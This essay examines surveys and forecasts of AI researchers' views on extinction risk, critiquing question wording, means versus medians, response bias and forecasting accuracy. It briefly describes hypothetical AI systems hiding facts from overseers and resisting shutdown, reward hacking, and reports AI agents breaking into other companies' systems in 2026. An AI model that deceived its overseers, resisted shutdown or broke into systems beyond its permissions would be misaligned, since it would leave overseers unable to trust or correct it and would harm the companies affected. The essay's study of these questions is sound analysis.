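In 2023 the median answer was 5% for both the general question and the 100-year version, but 10% for the version about losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way that advances in AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from advances in AI overall. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. The difference is small, but it shows that wording alone can double the median.

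People often shorten the question when they quote the answers. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The AI Impacts question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive. Grace says it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence it was a small part. Some respondents described other disasters in their comments.

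### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

In 2023 the mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In 2024 the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%.

The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers give very high answers and nobody can answer below zero. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 16.4%, and more than half of it comes from the person who said 80%. The median describes a typical researcher but doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. The mean uses everyone's answer, which makes sense if we have no idea who is right, but a few people can change it a lot.

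The median rose from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but a median can double without researchers becoming twice as worried, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If one of the two researchers in the example who said 5% now says 10%, the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises only from 16.4% to 17%. Something similar seems to have happened in the real surveys. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024, when AI Impacts pooled the three versions, the share was 51%. Once more than half of respondents say 10% or more, the median has to be at least 10%. The rise in the mean, about two percentage points, is a better guide to how much opinion changed.

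### Two dates for almost the same thing

The questions about timing give the strongest sign that the answers are unreliable. AI Impacts asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, which it defines as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each job better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern what will be feasible, not what employers will choose to do.

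Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, but survey respondents put it 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post on the 2023 results, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expected to have AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

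AI Impacts assigned respondents to its questions at random, so the gap is much too large to be explained by differences between the groups who answered. Grace and her colleagues suggested possible reasons in their paper on the 2023 survey, but said they did not know the explanation. The questions about occupations begin with particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may make people think harder about the obstacles. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may also feel that a job is more than its tasks, since somebody has to decide which tasks need doing and take responsibility when they go wrong, although deciding what to do is also a task.

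On my best reading of the definitions, the two dates should not be half a century apart, and we can't tell from these explanations which one researchers would defend if shown both. They may have taken "every task" to mean the ordinary tasks they had in mind, in which case 2042 is too early, or they may have let law, custom and customers' preferences affect their answers about occupations, in which case 2098 is too late.

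Both dates also depend on how the answers were combined. In 2023, for example, half of those who answered the HLMI question gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The result, 2047, summarizes 1,714 people's curves, and the typical respondent may not have named a date near it.

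Any estimate of risk that relies on these questions depends heavily on which one is used. Anna, the invented researcher whose risk estimate was a product of four factors, gave a 50% chance each to goals going wrong, safeguards failing and escalation, which is 12.5% for all three together. Suppose she takes the fourth factor, the chance of arrival by 2047, from the 2023 survey. The HLMI answers give her 50%, so the chance of a catastrophe from AI that arrives by then is about 6%. The answers about occupations give a 10% chance of arrival by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. If the chance rises steadily in between, it is about 15% in 2047, which lowers her estimate to about 2% even though her views about AI haven't changed.

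*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the 69-year gap as a framing effect, meaning a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. But it describes HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That would be much easier than automating every occupation, so a later date for occupations would make sense. The gap is strange only under the definition that AI Impacts actually used.

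The direction of change is more reliable than either date. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers' forecast for HLMI moved 18 years earlier, and their forecast for occupations moved 66 years earlier. Anyone who quotes one date should also quote the other.

### Did worried people answer more often?

Grace reported that at least 95% of respondents to the 2023 survey answered some version of each type of question about extinction. Some readers had mistakenly thought that most people skipped these questions, because only about a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year version. The others had received one of the other two versions.

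Low response rates are a more serious problem. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk had never opened the survey. Such selection can have large effects. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the general question before the discussion began, their mean answer was 50.5%.

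Grace points out that AI Impacts does far more to reach unconcerned people than the organisers of a public event do. It writes to every author it can find, and the invitation doesn't mention risk. Only about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, and 95% of those who answer at least one reach the end. AI Impacts also asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate in 2023 was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Only 10.3% said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, so AI safety researchers can't have been a large part of the sample.

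This is a good reply to the suspicion that activists produced the result, but it is weaker against the possibility that people who find all speculation about the future of AI silly deleted the email because of its subject. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, which is far too few to measure anything, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research.

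In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. Even if researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as everybody else, about 34% of the field would still have this serious worry. A bias that large seems unlikely, since the invitation didn't mention risk. Non-response is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but not to dismiss the overall finding.

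Critics have also raised concerns about who ran the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* drew attention to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular funder. In 2022 she also sent invitations under different institutions' names and logos and saw no pattern in the response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment. I would give the published questions more weight than either of her answers, because anyone can read them and look for bias.

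### Did the questions put the number there?

Scientific American also objected that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it. Grace replied that AI Impacts asks about the worst outcomes in several ways, and that the medians for all four questions in 2023 were 5% or 10%. But all four questions mention human extinction and ask for a percentage, so their similar medians can't show what people would say if nobody had raised the subject.

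*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey from the summer of 2024 that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In an RAI UK article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team wrote, "Our survey suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks.

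The UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, and Grace criticises its methods on several other grounds, but its results don't contradict hers. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of researchers said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. If AI Impacts had asked researchers for their one main worry, it might well have reported a figure close to UCL's 3%.

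Still, 3% is lower than one would expect if half the field had thought about the question and concluded that there is a 10% chance that everyone will die or permanently lose control. Most people who believed that would mention it. I suspect that many respondents had no estimate until AI Impacts asked for one, and that many who gave 10% were thinking of something less severe than extinction or something very far off.

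A related objection is that researchers aren't used to probabilities and write 5% when they mean "almost certainly not". Grace discusses a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. A drop that large would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

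Grace answers that somebody who believes the chance is tiny but wants to give a round percentage would write 0 or 1, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so because people who consider a risk negligible have little reason to keep thinking about it, so those who have thought about it a lot will tend to be the worried ones. The lightning examples may also have artificially lowered the answers. Until somebody repeats the experiment with machine-learning researchers, we don't know how firmly they hold their 5%.

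### Can people answer questions they have never considered?

Some critics say that researchers have no technical basis for predictions like these and that nobody should ask for them. Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried, and researchers' answers can show that this is false even if their forecasts are bad. Governments must also act on some guess about the future, whether they admit it or not.

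I think she is right about the claim that nobody is worried, since a survey is good evidence of what people say. She accepts that needing a guess doesn't make this one good. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates, and says it would often be better to analyse the problem properly than to act on the exact numbers.

Her defence against non-response bias strengthens this objection. If people who can barely remember thinking about superhuman AI give the same 5% median as everyone else, then activists didn't produce that figure, but it doesn't seem to come from study and reflection either. In most fields, we would expect people who had thought hard about a question to answer noticeably differently from people who hadn't.

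### Who was missing

The researchers who build the most capable systems are probably under-represented. According to Portfolio, the 2024 report attributes this to leading AI companies now publishing less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Grace doesn't address this directly in her 2025 replies. She says the 2023 median was at least 5% both among researchers in industry and among those in universities, but "industry" includes many companies that train nothing close to the most advanced models.

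*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Some worked at universities and others at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. If that difference holds generally, a survey with more company staff would probably produce earlier forecasts. It might not produce higher estimates of risk, because people who expect faster progress may also have more faith in their employers' safeguards. Both inferences are uncertain because the study covered only 25 people, chosen for their prominence.

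The survey's answers may also be out of date. Respondents gave them in December 2024, before AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

### A survey of people who work on AI risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted 272 experts about nearer-term dangers. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see how the group answered, and can then revise their answers. This lets them learn from each other but may also encourage them to conform. Almost 99% of the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 227 who named their type of employer, only nine worked for a frontier AI company, one that develops the most advanced models.

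NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the group's estimates of the chance that various problems would cause a catastrophe by 2030: 21.5% for AI acquiring dangerous capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and the development of weapons with AI, 18% for concentration of power, 16.6% for an AI race, and 12.8% for false information. We can't add these up, because one disaster could involve several of the problems.

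These numbers are higher than AI Impacts' median and cover a much shorter period, but they include far less severe outcomes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths would be about 1 in 8,000 of the world's population, and Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage. A wave of cyberattacks could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone, so someone could consistently give 21% to catastrophe and almost nothing to extinction.

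NDTV also reports a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if developers add no further safeguards. That can't be the overall chance if a single problem accounts for 21.5% under the same conditions, so the two articles may be describing different measures. Either way, the Delphi study is about serious harm this decade, so it isn't a more expert answer to AI Impacts' question. Its participants had also chosen to work on AI risk, which makes it even less useful as evidence of what machine-learning researchers in general believe.

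### Are the experts worried?

More than a few AI researchers take long-run risk seriously. In the 2024 survey, 26% gave at least a 25% chance of extinction or something comparable, and 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety. Even if non-response and odd wording inflated these figures considerably, the worried researchers would still be more than a fringe.

In 2023, 68% of surveyed researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Many researchers were both hopeful and worried. Of those optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. Worry doesn't lead to agreement about policy either. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 what pace of development would make people most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one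 and 29% the current one.

Machine-learning researchers have no agreed calculation of long-run risk like the one physicists made of whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. About half of them put it below 10%, while a quarter put it at 25% or more. Grace observes that experts who disagree this widely must be fairly inaccurate individually, on average, although the group as a whole could still be about right.

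For that to happen, their errors have to cancel out, which requires people to be wrong in different ways. The HLMI date gives some reason to doubt that they are. It moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts also widened its sample in 2023, but the most likely explanation is that thousands of researchers saw the same surprising product and changed their minds together. That may have been a reasonable response to new evidence, but people reacting to the same news can also be wrong in the same way.

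Averaging the answers can't make up for what the respondents don't know. One researcher may answer 1% because she has studied the case for concern and found a flaw in it, and another because he has never come across it, but AI Impacts gives both answers the same weight.

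## Have researchers who doubt the risk studied the arguments for it?

Researchers may doubt the risk because they have found a flaw in the case for concern or because they have never heard it. A survey can distinguish the two groups only if it includes questions about what people know as well as what they think. Field included both in the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, conducted during an AI safety fellowship at Cambridge.

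Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded. Safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents, and most of them came from the fellowship that supported the study. Their average scores on Field's questions about beliefs are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Any comparison between safety researchers and everybody else rests on a handful of people, mostly from one programme.

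### A vocabulary test

Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The ideas were the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight and coherent extrapolated volition. Scalable oversight means methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them. Coherent extrapolated volition, the most obscure of the four, is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed. The middle column below is 100% minus Field's two published figures.

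| | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The abstract of Field's paper misstates one of these results. It says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% knew something about it, and others had heard the name.

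Even the correct figures may make researchers look more ignorant than they are, because people can know an idea well without knowing its name. Field also asked about ideas from machine learning, and 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of them presumably do this at work. In addition, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37% knew anything about instrumental convergence. Some people must therefore have believed roughly what the term describes without knowing the term.

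The safety researchers knew less than the others about some machine-learning concepts, especially Markov random fields, a way of representing direct dependencies between variables. It would be silly to attribute their fear of AI to this gap. The other researchers may be calm because they haven't studied instrumental convergence. That explanation is more plausible because the concept is relevant to the danger, but it still needs evidence.

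### Tool or agent

Field found that people who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also tended to want advanced AI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect AI to develop self-preservation drives and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

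These are tendencies, and most respondents probably didn't fit neatly into either camp. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and keeps reading that it is 50% could reasonably hold both views.

The table shows average agreement with four of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

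| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The first two statements are about when and how advanced AI will arrive. Someone who expects present methods to fail has a reason for doubt that reading about instrumental convergence would not remove, because that argument describes what capable systems would do if they existed.

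### Does unfamiliarity cause doubt?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with its premises. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

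Among Field's respondents, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. But few people were familiar with it, and the reported percentages fit either 3 people out of 20 or 4 out of 26. The seven safety researchers were probably in this group, and their average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. Without them, the 15% rises to a little over 20%, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

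The link could also exist because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers are worried, and that 10 of those 20 read the literature, as do 10 of the 80 who aren't worried. Half of the readers are then worried, compared with an eighth of the non-readers, even though reading changed nobody's mind.

Field tried to test directly whether reading changed respondents' views. Respondents rated nine statements, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. Each was randomly assigned one of four passages: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

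Field takes this as a sign of settled worldviews and perhaps of defensiveness. But the reading took less than five minutes, and few people change their view of anything important in that time. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, which is too few to detect a moderate effect.

A longer presentation shifted people's views more at the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, then answered questions and objections. Of the 15 listeners who had known only a little about such arguments, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called their knowledge "expert level", none raised it and two lowered it. Soares is one of the study's two authors, and the audience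 had chosen to hear him.

Newcomers would probably move towards a good speaker's view whether or not he was right. The experts' answers are a little more interesting, though two people are too few to show a trend. Before the talk, those who knew the arguments well were no more worried than those who didn't.

Larger surveys link knowledge with worry, but only loosely. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median estimate of 9% for extinction or something similar, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. When asked instead about the overall effect of machines that can do every task, both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and those who had thought more gave a higher chance to an extremely good one (15% compared with 10%). *Analysis of AI Safety surveys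 for field-building insights* found in the 2022 data that concern rose with the amount of thought. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

These findings are all correlations, and even if reading the arguments did make researchers more worried, that would not show that the worry is correct. People who can define "rising sign" are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that is not evidence for astrology. Showing that doubters are wrong requires examining their reasons.

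### Putting the argument to researchers

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, presented the case for concern to 97 AI researchers and asked what they thought of it. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, and five from recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers the first 11 conversations published, describes paid video calls lasting 40 to 60 minutes.

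The invitation did not mention AI safety, so it shouldn't have put off people who dislike the subject. But Gates says that the response rate was very low and that this biased the sample towards friendly people.

Most of the interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates explained the problem using an imaginary AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. The first question was whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether this was dangerous. The second was about instrumental convergence. In the example, the AI notices that people keep stopping its plans, so it leaves awkward facts out of its memos to them. Nobody gave it a desire to survive, but avoiding interference helps it reach its target.

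Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have said both. Of the 91 who responded to the second argument, 55 called it valid at some point.

These interviews test Field's idea better than a vocabulary quiz does, because everyone heard the argument before judging it. Of the 55 people who accepted the first argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Roughly 53% of the people new to the term accepted the argument, compared with about 63% of those who knew the term. About 40% of the interviewees never accepted the argument after hearing it explained, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main cause of doubt. But many researchers had evidently never come across the argument and had no settled objection to it.

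Some of the people who rejected the arguments expected developers to solve alignment as part of their normal work, or to catch problems in testing. Others thought that perfect alignment was unnecessary, or pointed out that humans aren't perfectly aligned with one another. Seventeen considered the misuse of AI a bigger problem, and eleven considered other large-scale risks more dangerous.

The most common objection to the second argument was that nobody would design an objective that gave a system such incentives. In its simple form, this misses the argument's point that the incentive appears without anyone designing it. A more careful version, that designers could deliberately train systems to accept being switched off, is a serious proposal. Others commonly replied that people or other AI systems would oversee the AI, which means they accepted the incentive and relied on safeguards. A researcher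 who briefly answers "no" may therefore have either misunderstood the argument or found its weakest step.

Acceptance also seemed to vary by research field. About 57% of the computer-vision researchers never accepted the first argument, compared with about 30% of those in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards and reward hacking is a familiar problem. Each group had only about 20 people. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments, though this was one of dozens of correlations the analysis tested.

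Of the 82 interviewees who answered a follow-up email five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. The question about beliefs didn't cover the direction of any change, and people who had never accepted the first argument reported a lasting effect more often than those who had. One person classified most of the answers and knew whose they were, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

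### What the worried get wrong

The evidence so far concerns whether researchers who doubt the risk know the arguments for it. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also asked researchers how much people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and what the main misunderstandings are. Most of the 118 people who answered the first part thought misunderstanding played a large role, and 74 people named a specific misunderstanding.

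Many of the complaints were about the technology itself. Respondents said that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the present rate of progress (13 answers), overestimate what current systems can do (10), and underestimate the distance from narrow tasks to open-ended ones (9). Eleven mentioned the idea that AI will control or come into conflict with us. Others blamed fiction (7) or cited the assumption that AI will be human-like or sentient (6) and the belief that it will go outside its programming (5). Two people thought the public instead overestimates the distance to strong AI.

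Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, read the first three complaints about technology as one view, that AI looks impressive on a few examples, fails on slight variations of them, and needs every problem to be well specified. She thought it would be shocking if she were right and the researchers wrong about the state of their own field, and she tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had believed.

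She gave less weight to their remarks about conflict and unemployment, since those are social questions that social scientists haven't settled. She also suspected that researchers were misunderstanding the disagreement. Many take it for granted that nobody should worry about something decades away, so they assume that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon.

The complaint about AI going outside its programming is a fair correction to films in which a robot rebels. It doesn't address the alignment argument, which is about systems that do exactly what their training rewarded, as OpenAI's boat did.

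The question was too broad to show what researchers thought of the strongest argument for concern. As Grace noted, "people's concerns" covers both Russell's technical worries and newspaper stories about killer robots. The complaints about current systems were also about the systems of 2016, and reasons like these need to be checked again whenever the systems improve.

### Doubt that survives reading

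Some doubters know the literature in detail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the best-known defences of instrumental convergence and argues that they don't establish a claim strong enough to support the conclusion that AI will seek power and endanger humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar case about the problem of switching AI off.

Both objections concern the gap between the claim that staying switched on would be useful for many goals and the conclusion that this would lead to catastrophe. Money is also useful for many goals, yet most people who could use more of it never rob a bank, because they care about other things, expect to be caught, or don't consider it. The catastrophic conclusion also requires that an AI system would try to stay on, that it would do so despite whatever its training taught it about obeying people, and that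 it would succeed when people tried to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that premises this strong don't follow from the usefulness of staying on and that nobody has yet supported them adequately. It also considers the evidence from existing systems and finds that the case for catastrophic difficulty would need substantially more.

A gap in an argument for danger doesn't show that AI is safe. Someone who accepts both papers should stop treating instrumental convergence as proof of doom, but may still think that a system would resist being switched off. They would want to test this by experiment.

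Other informed doubters distrust the whole method of argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes statements by public figures, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who says claims of existential risk are untestable, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks he has described a specific way AI could escape and kill everyone. It concludes that they disagree partly about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence". Field cites a related distinction that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt draws between engineers who reason from problems in existing systems and philosophers who reason about the extreme case of very advanced ones.

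Distrust of abstract argument can be rational. Suppose a researcher thinks that 1% of dramatic predictions like this one are true, and that clever people can construct a persuasive argument for 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Hearing a persuasive argument should then raise her estimate from 1% to only about 3%, even if she can't find anything wrong with it. If an experiment then gives a result that is 20 times as likely when the prediction is true as when it is false, her estimate should rise to about 38%. She can therefore think the argument through and still give it much less weight than the experiment.

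The numbers are invented, and her rule has two weaknesses. It evaluates the argument only as a whole, although she could check its premises, as the two papers on instrumental convergence and shutdown do. It also doesn't specify how to act on an estimate of 3%, at which Szilard would have started preparing.

Objections based on missing data can quickly become outdated. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that sixty years after the first predictions of an intelligence explosion, "none of the prerequisite phenomena have materialised", and that this should make us more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near term. One of its examples is "strategic misalignment", in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal by planning ways around the people in charge. But for most of those sixty years no AI system was capable of this, so its absence during that time is almost no evidence against the risk.

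The following year, AI agents broke into other companies' systems. A sceptic who had cited the absence of such incidents as evidence against the risk has to count these as evidence for it. People can reasonably disagree about whether the break-ins were strategic misalignment or a cruder form of reward hacking, and they were far from an attempt to take over the world.

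## How accurate have researchers' forecasts about AI been?

People have predicted the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed without it. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions that gave a date. More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after making their prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

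Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace pointed out in 2016 that the published data did not divide people into those two groups. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that they had made an error. Their comparison therefore does not show that expertise is useless for predicting AI. The evidence that people tend to predict AI in about twenty years does not depend on that column.

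*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on AI Impacts' first survey, gives reasons for and against trusting researchers' forecasts. A long study of political forecasting had found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and scientific breakthroughs may be even harder to predict than politics. But progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been regular over long periods, so researchers might forecast well by extending trends in their own field. The survey's respondents also forecast many specific achievements for the following ten years, which would let people check their reliability.

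### The milestones of 2016

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander graded 32 milestones from the 2016 survey and compared the forecasts with those AI Impacts collected when it asked the same questions again in 2022. The table shows a selection. Each forecast is the median year in which respondents thought AI would have an even chance of success.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | When AI did it, according to Alexander |
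|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in the Python language | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
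| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander counted six milestones that the 2016 respondents predicted too early and six that they predicted too late. They were badly wrong only about Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would master by then.

The count is less impressive than it looks. In 2023, a forecast that AI would reach a milestone in 2026 could have been proved wrong only if AI had already reached it. Alexander also calls the grading hard and subjective, and his tables are inconsistent on two milestones. When he grades the 2016 forecasts, he says that AI can transcribe accented speech as well as a human and turn a video into a 3D model, but when he grades the 2022 forecasts, he says that it can't do either. Without those two, AI beat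 the 2016 forecasts on four milestones instead of six.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. AI reached nine milestones earlier than they expected and none later, and in eight of those cases they had given less than a 10% chance that it would happen so soon. AI had already reached some of the nine before the survey. For example, an AI system beat leading poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this to take until 2027. They may have assumed that they had misunderstood a question about something AI had already done. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to master the tasks also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the real order.

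Very few people answered both surveys, so the 2022 respondents could have been worse forecasters. Alexander offers another explanation, based on Platt's Law, the observation that predictions of advanced AI always put it about 30 years away. If people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, they will give a similar number whenever they are asked, and how skilled they seem will depend on when the breakthrough comes. The surveys were six years apart, so the typical forecast would have moved six years later if respondents had always given the same number of years. It moved three years later, halfway between that and keeping to the same date.

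The forecasts support this explanation. The median answer was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 milestones in 2016, and exactly five years away for 16 of them in 2022. Respondents had noticed that AI was improving faster, but they seem to have expressed this by choosing a smaller round number rather than working out how far each task was from a solution.

The longest-range forecasts from 2016 now look the least accurate. Respondents expected AI to match the top Putnam competitors in 2051, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Olympiad is for school pupils and the Putnam is for undergraduates, so this does not prove the forecast wrong, but 2051 now looks too late.

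### Experts against practised forecasters

AI researchers may forecast badly because they have had little practice at it, so in 2021 Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on two difficult benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters underestimated progress both then and in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

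The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared the two kinds of forecaster on a much larger scale. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly on geopolitics and economics. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could argue and revise again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

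Rose Hadshar reports that superforecasters and AI experts gave very different forecasts about AI. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
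| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

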